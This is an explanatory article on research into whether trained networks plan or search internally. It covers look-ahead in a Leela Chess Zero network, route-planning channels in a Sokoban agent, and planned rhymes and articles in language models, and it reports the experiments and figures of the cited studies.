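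The accuracy of this summary depends on how the search passes values up the tree. In alpha-beta search, the principal variation ends at the one leaf that supplied the root's value. Monte Carlo tree search averages the values of many leaves. In the earlier three-move example, the winning move had about 635 visits, so an expected line of ten positions would supply less than 2% of that move's average value. A mistake at the end of the line may therefore have hardly affected the choice.

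Exact reasons can also be too long to read. If the opponent has three turns before a forced checkmate and 30 legal replies each time, a complete proof has to cover 27,000 lines of play.

Automatic summaries can also mislead by treating all estimates as equally reliable. Kowalski and colleagues' system described a position in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, as balanced, yet it listed 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins. The chosen move received 1,111 of the 4,671 simulations, and the others averaged about 16 each. With so few simulations, many of the 89 moves probably looked like wins by luck.

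In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues had a language model answer questions about a saved search tree. The tree came from an agent that had to cross a small grid of slippery ice without falling into holes. Of the model's 21 answers, 15 mentioned all the evidence that the team checked for, but this does not show that they gave the right reasons. One answer correctly named the action with the highest average value, but it left out one of the four possible actions without explanation and gave the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next.

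If the saved tree has too little information about an action, Lu and colleagues' system runs more simulations before it answers. These can show whether the action was a bad idea, but not why the agent rejected it, because they were run after the decision.

Rerunning the search is a better test of a summary. Suppose that, according to a summary, the search rejected a move because of one strong reply. An observer can play the move, forbid that reply and search again. If the move's value barely rises, the reply was not the main reason. Each check requires another search, and it tests only whether the summary describes the search accurately, since the same network scores the positions in the rerun.

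## Look-ahead inside a chess network

A policy network produces no search tree for an observer to read, but it could still work out some later moves in its activations. Researchers have looked for this in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which plays at master strength without search. They found that in some positions its choice of move depends on information about later moves. There is much weaker evidence that it compares alternatives, as a search does.

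### What would count as search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space", which can consist of possible actions or plans, for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system fits this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in very well because a person searched for a good design, but the cap itself runs no search. A trained network may likewise perform well without searching.

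Designers can build a search into a single pass of a network. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, which performs a tree search as part of the network's own computation. It is an open question whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

Look-ahead is a weaker property than search. At the junction, a network looks ahead if it turns left because its activations carry information about the 5 at the later exit. It searches only if it also works out what turning right leads to, compares the 5 with the 3 and takes the larger.

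In *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* (2022), Millidge doubts that current networks search internally, because their forward pass has a fixed length, they can't loop back through the same layers, and they have no built-in support for the branching that tree search needs. One reader replied that this was too confident, because nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser requires. The Leela network in the studies below has 15 layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence but doesn't rule out following several lines of play in parallel.

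### A knight sacrifice

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied this policy network without external search. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The team guessed that the network might also store information about later moves at the squares those moves involve.

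The researchers needed positions where look-ahead was likely, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They discarded every puzzle that a much smaller network could solve. Of the rest, they kept the about 22,500 puzzles where Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%.

In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook move is the third. The knight move loses a piece and makes sense only because of the rook move.

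Activation patching required a second version of each position. The team tried hundreds of small changes, such as adding a pawn or shifting a piece, looking for one that ruined the winning move for Leela but barely affected the small network's output. Such a change probably matters for a subtle reason. In the example, the change was on h6. The team then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

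In the early layers, patching h6 did the most damage, which is unsurprising because only that square differed. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In the late layers, it was g6, where the knight was about to move.

The same pattern held on average. The team measured damage as the fall in the log-odds of the correct move:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

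At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log-odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For a strict comparison, the team took the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

### From the later move back to the first

If the network uses the rook move to choose the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6. In a transformer, *attention heads* move information between squares. Each head computes a weight for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much information moves from one square to the other. Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 heads one at a time, and patching one head in layer 12 had by far the largest effect.

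In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one carrying information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to about 18% or less. Setting all of the head's other 4,095 weights to zero instead had a much smaller effect.

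Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. The team identified 78 heads whose weights followed the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from its landing square, while still allowing the move itself. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, this kind of block lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

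Finally, the team trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. After layer 12 it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the accuracy didn't come from the probe alone. The task was easier because the probe received the first move's landing square and each puzzle had a single, mostly forced line. The patching results show that the network's output also depends on the third move's landing square.

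### How far ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer lines in the same network. The seventh move in a line is the player's fourth, after three replies by the opponent. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they were only slightly more accurate than on a random network. Patching that move's square had a small effect. Cruz concluded that the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

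The results depended heavily on the type of position. Patching the third move's square had the largest effect when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, as when the pawn takes the knight. The effect was smaller when all three moves landed on different squares, and smallest when the third move landed where the opponent had just moved. In the last two groups, no single attention head had a strong effect. The layer-12 head mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines.

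The ordering was similar further along the line. When the capture happened at the fourth move instead of the second, the fifth move's square became important, as the third move's had been. This suggests a mechanism that works at several distances, but Cruz formed the rule from these same puzzles and found exceptions to it.

Cruz also wrote that the results can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. A network could learn from many games that a knight sacrifice near the king tends to work when a rook can reach the right file. Its output would then depend on h4, and a probe could predict the rook move, even if the network never followed the line. The heads for each type of piece are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because they would work for any square and many kinds of attack. The strong dependence on captures and checkmates supports the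 explanation. Planning and pattern matching may differ only in degree, since a pattern general enough to cover any piece on any square does much the same thing as following the line.

Cruz suggested testing networks on positions unlike their training data, or under slightly different rules. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses unfamiliar boards and chess variants to test whether networks still make legal moves and adapt their strategy. Such tests make memorised patterns less useful, but researchers would have to combine them with patching to show whether later moves influenced the choice.

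### Which positions the evidence covers

Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of the puzzles they started with, and puzzles are already unusual positions, so their averages don't describe ordinary play. The selection was reasonable for finding the effect, since it is hard to look for a line inside a network without knowing which line to look for. They did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

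Filtering also increased the share of puzzles with sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles the first two moves landed on the same square, compared with 47% before filtering. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker and the result for the layer-12 head was reversed. Removing its other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one from the third move to the first. The head's role in passing information back therefore seems specific to certain tactics.

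*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the tests on puzzles that the full network gets wrong. The researchers read a move choice from every layer by switching off the later layers and passing the activations straight to the output stage. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer's top choice was the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues.

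The network still showed signs of look-ahead. The third move's square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers, and a probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. By the team's test, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles suitable for patching. The finding therefore extends to failures, but only on tactical puzzles where some layer had found the answer.

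The team also estimated how often the network needed this information. They took puzzles where look-ahead was present and the layer before last still ranked the right move first, and cut the single connection from the third move to the first in the layer-12 head. The right move lost its top place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 5.8% when they cut the head's strongest other connection. Cutting the matching connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%, against 7.5% for the equivalent control. These are lower limits, because the information may also travel by other routes.

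### When the network overrides its own solution

In one forgotten puzzle, the winning move sacrifices a rook. The move's probability was 88% at layer 10 but only 12% in the final output, behind two safer rook moves. Such cases were typical, as 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in about two-thirds of them the network chose a quiet move instead.

The team suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions. They tested this by steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved.

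The training objective doesn't explain the network's mistakes. The team ran the search that Leela's developers use to produce training labels, and the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. A network that matched its labels perfectly would have solved nearly all of these puzzles.

An observer who found the winning line in the network's activations could still predict the wrong move, because other influences on the output can outweigh look-ahead.

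The late layers also contribute most of the network's strength. A policy read from layer 11 had a rating of 1117, while the full network's was 2268. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at different skill levels, uses deeper layers at higher skill settings. Neither result shows that the extra computation is look-ahead, since late layers could also be combining simpler judgements.

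### One line or several

The evidence so far concerns a single good line of moves. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

Cruz studied puzzles where Leela had two leading candidates for the first move, each with its own likely continuation. Only about 600 of some 4 million puzzles met the conditions, and the four groups in the patching results contained between 36 and 111 puzzles each. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, so the network seems to represent the continuations of both candidates.

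This could happen even if the network never compares the two lines. Lowering one move's score always raises the probabilities of the others, so two separate calculations, each judging its own move, would give the same result. Cruz found that the layer-12 head handled the two lines independently in these puzzles, although some hand-made positions with two checkmates showed links between them.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* supports the idea that a newer Leela network calculates its candidate moves separately. The paper splits the network's activity into features and finds the 100 that most affected each of the two top-rated moves. On average, the two sets shared only about 7% of their combined features, with 1.6% shared when the network rated one move clearly higher and 8.4% when it rated them about equally. Part of this separation comes from the network's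 design, which computes each move's score from the squares the piece moves from and to.

The same study examines a position where White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network assigned this move a probability of only 28.8%, while another capture received 35.8%. Some of the network's features tracked whether a bishop supported the queen on h7 and whether an enemy rook defended the square. When the team altered the network's activations as if the rook did defend h7, the probability of the checkmating move fell to 9.3%. The bishop's support and the absence of a defending rook are facts about the current board, and together they can indicate a checkmate without the network representing the position after the move.

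They can also mislead it. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the network's probability for the winning move to 91.7%. A search using the rules of chess would have found the checkmate after one step, with or without that pawn. This is a single case, but it shows that the network's calculation can be very different from checking what each move leads to.

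The forgotten puzzles show the same gap on a larger scale. In 97% of them, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. A program that tried both moves and ran the network once on each resulting position would therefore have preferred the correct one. The network could judge the next position well when given it as input, but it did not reliably use that ability in a single pass from the current position.

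To show a clear case of internal search as Hubinger and colleagues define it, researchers would have to find two or more lines of play represented in the network, find a common objective by which the network scores them, and show that the scores decide the move. A good test would be a position with a tempting line that has a hidden refutation. If the network is searching, it should represent both the line and the refutation, and return to the tempting move when researchers remove the refutation from its activations.

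## Planning inside a Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence of planning inside a trained network comes from a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The chess studies found that a network's move can depend on a line of later moves. In the Sokoban network, researchers have found representations of competing routes, the connections that extend those routes, and a process that replaces one route with another.

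A Sokoban player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Even a box on a target can be a problem if it blocks the only way to another box. An early push can therefore ruin a level many moves later, so researchers often use the game to study planning.

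### A memory laid out like the board

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could learn to plan without a world model or a built-in search. Their network, *DRC* (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), learned from rewards alone: 10 for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. They trained it with a policy gradient, using a learned value estimate as the baseline.

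The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 maps of the board, called *channels*, and each channel stores one number per square. The network updates the channels with *kernels*, small grids of weights that combine the values at a square and its neighbours. It applies the same kernels at every square, so what it learns about pushing a box to the right in one place also works elsewhere.

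For each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run through the layers is a *tick*. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue work it began several moves earlier.

After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large network without memory solved 96%, and an earlier system designed to simulate future moves solved 84%. DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

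Guez and colleagues also tested whether extra computation time helped by making trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the board stayed the same. The networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. DRC's memory changes with every tick, so it can improve its answer while it waits, like an anytime algorithm. A network without a memory would gain nothing, because the same input always gives it the same output.

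Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels, but it took much longer. A nine-layer version of DRC solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a smaller DRC network solved 94% in 10 hours.

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone and did not examine the network's activations.

### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues examined the internals of a DRC network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The usual definitions of planning assume an explicit world model, which this agent lacks, so they set three conditions for planning that do not depend on one. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and they must influence its actions.

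To find plans, the team trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square.

The team scored the probes with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the real pushes and raises few false alarms. For box pushes, the probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. The same kind of probe scored at most 0.31 when it read the square's contents from the board instead, but this is a weak baseline because one square's contents reveal little about the future. When the probes also read the eight surrounding squares, they scored about 0.93 on the network's memory and 0.41 on the board, so the network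 had computed information about future pushes that the probes could not read directly from the board.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The team also tested whether the network stored a list of its next ten actions, but probes for this did only slightly better than probes given the board alone. The plan seems to represent what will happen on each square, but not when.

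The evidence for the second condition, evaluation, consists mostly of examples on hand-made levels. In one, the decoded plan at first routed a box down a corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box and its target. Within a few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. Bush and colleagues also changed levels partway through. The plan changed in all five published examples where they added a wall across a planned route, and in three of the five where they removed a wall to open a shorter route. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

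### Redirecting the agent

For the third condition, the team used the probes to steer the agent. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to every square on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the vector for the direction that leads along it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Each figure covers 200 levels and is an average over five probes.

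| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

Random vectors of similar size worked up to a third of the time, so merely disturbing the short route may explain some of the effect, but it does not explain most of it. In the published examples, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, as it should if the agent acts on the plan.

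### What extra thinking time does

Bush and colleagues then connected the plans to the gains from standing still. They held the agent in place for five steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 levels and decoded its plan after each tick. The decoded plans became steadily better predictions of the agent's later actions.

A second test used a corridor with a box and a target at the far end. Another target lay in the corridor's entrance, with a box right next to it. Pushing that box onto that target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. To avoid this, the agent has to take account of what is at the far end. These are the numbers of extra steps it needed to solve at least half of the levels:

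| Corridor length (squares) | Extra steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The network needs about one more computation step for every four squares of corridor, as one would expect if it extends a route square by square from the far end. There is no obvious reason why applying a rule of thumb such as "don't block corridors" would take longer in a longer corridor.

The plans and the benefit from waiting also appeared together in training. The team tested copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps, and the copies with more readable plans showed a larger increase in levels solved when given extra time. This is a correlation, and many things improve together early in training. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) followed another DRC network through longer training. That network's benefit from waiting appeared within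 70 million steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, probably because the network had learned to solve more of those without waiting. The network also often paused unprompted for a few steps before acting, and its plan changed faster during these pauses.

### Channels that store future moves

Probes show where a network stores a plan, but not how it makes one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of a DRC network trained for two billion steps. They didn't need probes to find the plan, because individual channels stored it. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

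The team inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as *path channels*, which store future moves of boxes, the player or both. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover later ones. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then a short-term channel stores it.

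To test the labels, the team erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The channels still worked but could no longer keep a plan from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because there are more path channels, the team also erased a random 37 of them, which still cut the rate by 41.3%.

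Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to change the move the agent was about to make. This worked 88.1% of the time when they edited the box and player channels together, 86.3% with box channels alone and 53.2% with player channels alone. The player figure is lower partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Edits based on probes worked less often, at 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. The researchers think this is because the probes also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

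### How a route grows

The network builds a route from both ends. One set of kernels detects boxes and targets and switches on path channels next to them. Other kernels then extend the route from there. If "box right" is high at one square, a forward kernel raises "box right" at the next square to the right, where the box would end up. A backward kernel raises it at the square to the left, where the box would have come from. The two segments grow towards each other until they meet.

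Other kernels turn a route by passing a value from one channel to another, such as from "box down" to "box right". These are weaker than the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so routes tend to turn only when something is in the way. Walls put negative values into the path channels, which stops routes from running through walls.

These kernels encode where a box ends up after a push and which pushes are impossible, so the network has learned part of a world model.

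When two directions compete at the same square, the short-term channels suppress each other and only the stronger one stays active. The team built a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared in the channels at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. After the team cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

### One plan, formed and revised

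Taufeeque and colleagues followed a single plan on a 20×20 level, four times the area of the boards used in training. It developed like this:

1. One route grows forward from the box while another grows backward from the target.
2. The backward route reaches a junction. It can go straight on, which means that the box would arrive from above, or turn, which means that the box would arrive from the left. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so "box down" wins and the route continues upwards.
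3. It meets a wall, turns, and runs along a "box right" channel until it meets a second wall.
4. The second wall puts a strong negative value into the channel. The same kernels that extended the route now carry the negative value back along it.
5. "Box down" weakens at the junction, so "box right" can take over there.
6. The route grows in this new direction and connects with the one coming from the box.

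So far the agent has explored a dead end, abandoned it and found another way, in its activations. To check that the negative values caused the agent to back out, the team made the values at the walls near the dead end positive. The network then failed to back out and planned a route straight through the wall.

They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The second figure is lower at least partly because short-term channels also use negative values to select between competing directions.

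### Why long routes fade

The network often fails on much larger boards because its routes fade as they get longer. If each extension kept 90% of the previous value, only 12% would be left after 20 squares. On a 40×40 version of the level above, the original network could not extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares.

The team knew which kernels maintain the routes, so they multiplied those kernels' weights by a constant, and the strengthened network solved the 40×40 level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a network at 1.4 stuck in a loop on that level, so 1.2 is probably correct. If the kernels are too strong, the network can't drop a bad route.

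The route-building part of the network works on larger boards, but the final stage, which turns the memory into a move, accepts only 10×10 boards. For these tests, the team replaced that stage with a small probe.

### Does the network score its plans?

Taufeeque and colleagues call DRC a *mesa-optimizer*, the term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for a trained system that itself searches for good options. They compare the values in the path channels to value estimates, because targets add positive values, walls add negative ones, and both spread along a route and help decide which route the agent chooses.

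Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an objective that the system explicitly represents, and the evidence that this agent has one is weaker. The training reward penalizes every step, so a shorter route gets more reward, but the path channels don't record length. The team placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

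Normally the shorter route wins because it connects first. The network therefore usually finds short routes without comparing their lengths, and giving the longer route a head start can make the network choose it. The Sokoban network represents alternatives and chooses between them, which nobody has clearly shown for the chess network, but the choice works more like a race than a search that scores each plan.

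The team could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They also can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

### What the architecture contributed

The mechanism does not seem to be specific to one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more DRC networks they trained separately, and mutual suppression between directions in most of them. In the main network, this suppression appeared after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training.

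All five networks have the same design, however, and it suits the game unusually well. A small kernel connects neighbouring squares, which are the only ones a push changes. The starting points and targets are visible, so the network can build a route from both ends. The game also has no randomness and no opponent.

Guez and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the memory's grid layout matters more than repeated ticks. When they replaced DRC's memory with an ordinary one that had no spatial layout, but kept the three layers and three ticks, the network solved only 74% of the easy levels. A smaller network of this type gained nothing from standing still. A network with nine layers and one tick performed about as well as the standard version. A network with one layer and nine ticks did worse, but it also had far fewer parameters.

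Planning may not require a memory either. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without one, which has to build its plan within a single forward pass. They also report preliminary evidence from a simplified version of Pac-Man. But the network without a memory still processes the board as a grid, and Pac-Man is also played on a grid. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an environment that matches its design less closely. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer might learn a different algorithm, even for Sokoban.

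### AI agents repeat the investigation

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) had six AI agents investigate the same question: whether a trained Sokoban player formed internal plans and how those plans guided its behaviour. The agents ran on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and worked in a shared environment called Station, where they chose their own experiments and read each other's papers. They had no internet access and no help from people.

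Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts. A part counted as rediscovered only if the agents' final report stated it and gave evidence for it. Over three runs, the agents rediscovered 8.33 parts on average, or 75.8%. They recovered nearly all the findings about probes, 64% of those about how plans form and 61% of those about interventions. Other automated research systems with at least as much time for experiments recovered between 6% and 19%.

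The agents could find the network's plan but had trouble explaining how the network built it. They did not discover that the network plans from both ends at once. They also spent much of their effort on proposals that went beyond the original paper's findings. One of its authors rated 24 of these and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they pursued minor details.

This is a useful check on the original research, but it is not fully independent. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers. The original appeared in April 2025, and some of the models were trained on data collected as late as January 2026, which may have included its results. Du and Chung acknowledge this, but point out that the agents still had to produce experimental evidence and that the other systems, which used the same models, recovered very little.

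## Planning inside a language model before the words appear

The Sokoban network stores its future moves on a grid that matches the game's board, but a language model has no such grid. Some language models still represent a word well before they write it, even though their first stage of training scores them only on the next token. In a few cases, researchers have shown that this representation affects the words in between. This is called *latent planning* because it takes place in the model's activations and not in its text.

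### Why a next-token model might represent later words

Sometimes the next word depends on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word is probably "a" or "an", depending on the noun that follows. Suppose the only likely nouns are "accountant", with a probability of 0.8, and "bookkeeper", with 0.2. The best prediction for "an" is then the total probability of the nouns that need it:

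P("an") = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

A model can reach 0.8 either by working out the noun first or by learning that "an" often follows text of this kind, without representing "accountant" at all. Both methods give the same training loss.

A model may also store information for later use. In a transformer, each position can read the activations at earlier positions, so when training lowers the loss on a later token, it also adjusts the earlier computation that contributed to the prediction. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two ways early activations can become useful later. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help with a later one. With *breadcrumbs*, what the model computes for the next token also happens to be useful later.

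To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, the researchers trained some models "myopically", meaning that training did not adjust computation at earlier tokens to reduce the loss on later ones. This removes the incentive for pre-caching but still allows breadcrumbs. The results suggested that models like GPT-2 do little pre-caching and that larger models do more.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) looked for the same distinction in Google's Gemma 2. It trained simple linear predictors to guess tokens several places ahead from the model's activations. These predictors relied more on features that help with the next token than on features that seemed to be pre-cached. So a probe that can predict later words may be detecting by-products of ordinary next-word prediction.

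The task also affects how far ahead the information reaches. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models that had learned an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while models that had learned to find paths also carried a good deal about much later tokens. This makes sense because the first step of a path is correct only if the rest of the path reaches the goal.

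### A rhyme chosen in advance

Rhyming is a convenient test of planning because the last word of a line has to meet a condition that the reader knows in advance. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, credit Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic with the first causal evidence of latent planning in a language model, published in 2025. The Anthropic team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

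To test whether the model planned its rhyme or improvised most of the second line and found a rhyme only at the end, the team trained a *transcoder*, a second network that imitates parts of the first using features that are easier to interpret. They then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

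When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, from "like a starving", which suits an animal, to "a powerful", which suits a habit. The team also traced the word "like" back to the "rabbit" features.

In 25 other poems, researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention had no effect at any position other than the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

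A diagram of a transcoder's features describes the original model only as accurately as the transcoder imitates it. The interventions are stronger evidence because the team observed their effects in the original model's output. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that the evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model, so outside researchers can't reproduce it. They and two other teams have since run similar tests on models that anyone can download.

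### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. In *forward planning*, a representation in the model's activations causes the model to write a particular word or concept beyond the next token. In *backward planning*, the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for the later one. The "rabbit" features meet both conditions, since they affected the rhyme and the comparison leading up to it.

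When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning, but it would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is". This is unlikely, because "is" would be a good guess whatever the capital was.

Decoding a later word with a probe satisfies neither condition. If a model is writing the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can probably predict many of the coming numbers, but the task doesn't require a plan.

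Maar and colleagues use the same two terms but are less strict about what the model has to represent. For them, a planning representation can encode a property of the later word, such as its rhyme, without specifying the word itself. This difference explains part of the disagreement about rhymes.

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested the sentence about financial records, and others like it, on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct, because "a" is the more common article. Only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models always chose "a".

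Smaller models can fail at this sort of task even when they can predict which word is coming. In a related test, models had to continue from "Now there" after a passage in which four of five dogs had left. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog remained but produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

In the 14B model, features for accounting were active at the word "is", before the model had written the article. These activated others that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activated features that promote "an". To test this chain, the researchers set the planning features to zero in cases where a model had answered correctly, which made "an" less likely. They also multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, and "an" became much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features did not help.

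Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a", so the planning features seem to matter mainly when the model has to go against its usual choice. The 4B and 8B models also had far fewer of these features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. They appear to have the mechanism but use it unreliably.

A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the planning features seem to work largely through the features that promote the article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is harder to believe of "is 1 dog", where they also found planning features.

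The example meets both conditions, but the model plans only one word beyond the next one. Rhyming couplets test whether models can plan over a whole line.

### Three studies of rhyming couplets

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They used ten groups of rhyming words and 105 opening lines for each group. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated a steering vector from 85 lines of each kind:

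steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ight" lines − average activation for "-ing" lines)

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word worked in every model. All but a few of the weakest models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed correctly without steering. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

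To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the rest. The model could return to the original rhyme only by using the remaining words of the second line. Every model returned to the original rhyme group more often than chance. Part of this effect could come from the subject, since a line about a bird's wing may lead to "singing" without any plan to rhyme. But second lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one, even though the first line had not changed. This is better evidence that the planned rhyme affected the earlier words.

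Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result with Qwen-3. They suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, a sizeable effect given that even the 14B model rhymed only about 60% of the time without interference. The models therefore showed forward planning.

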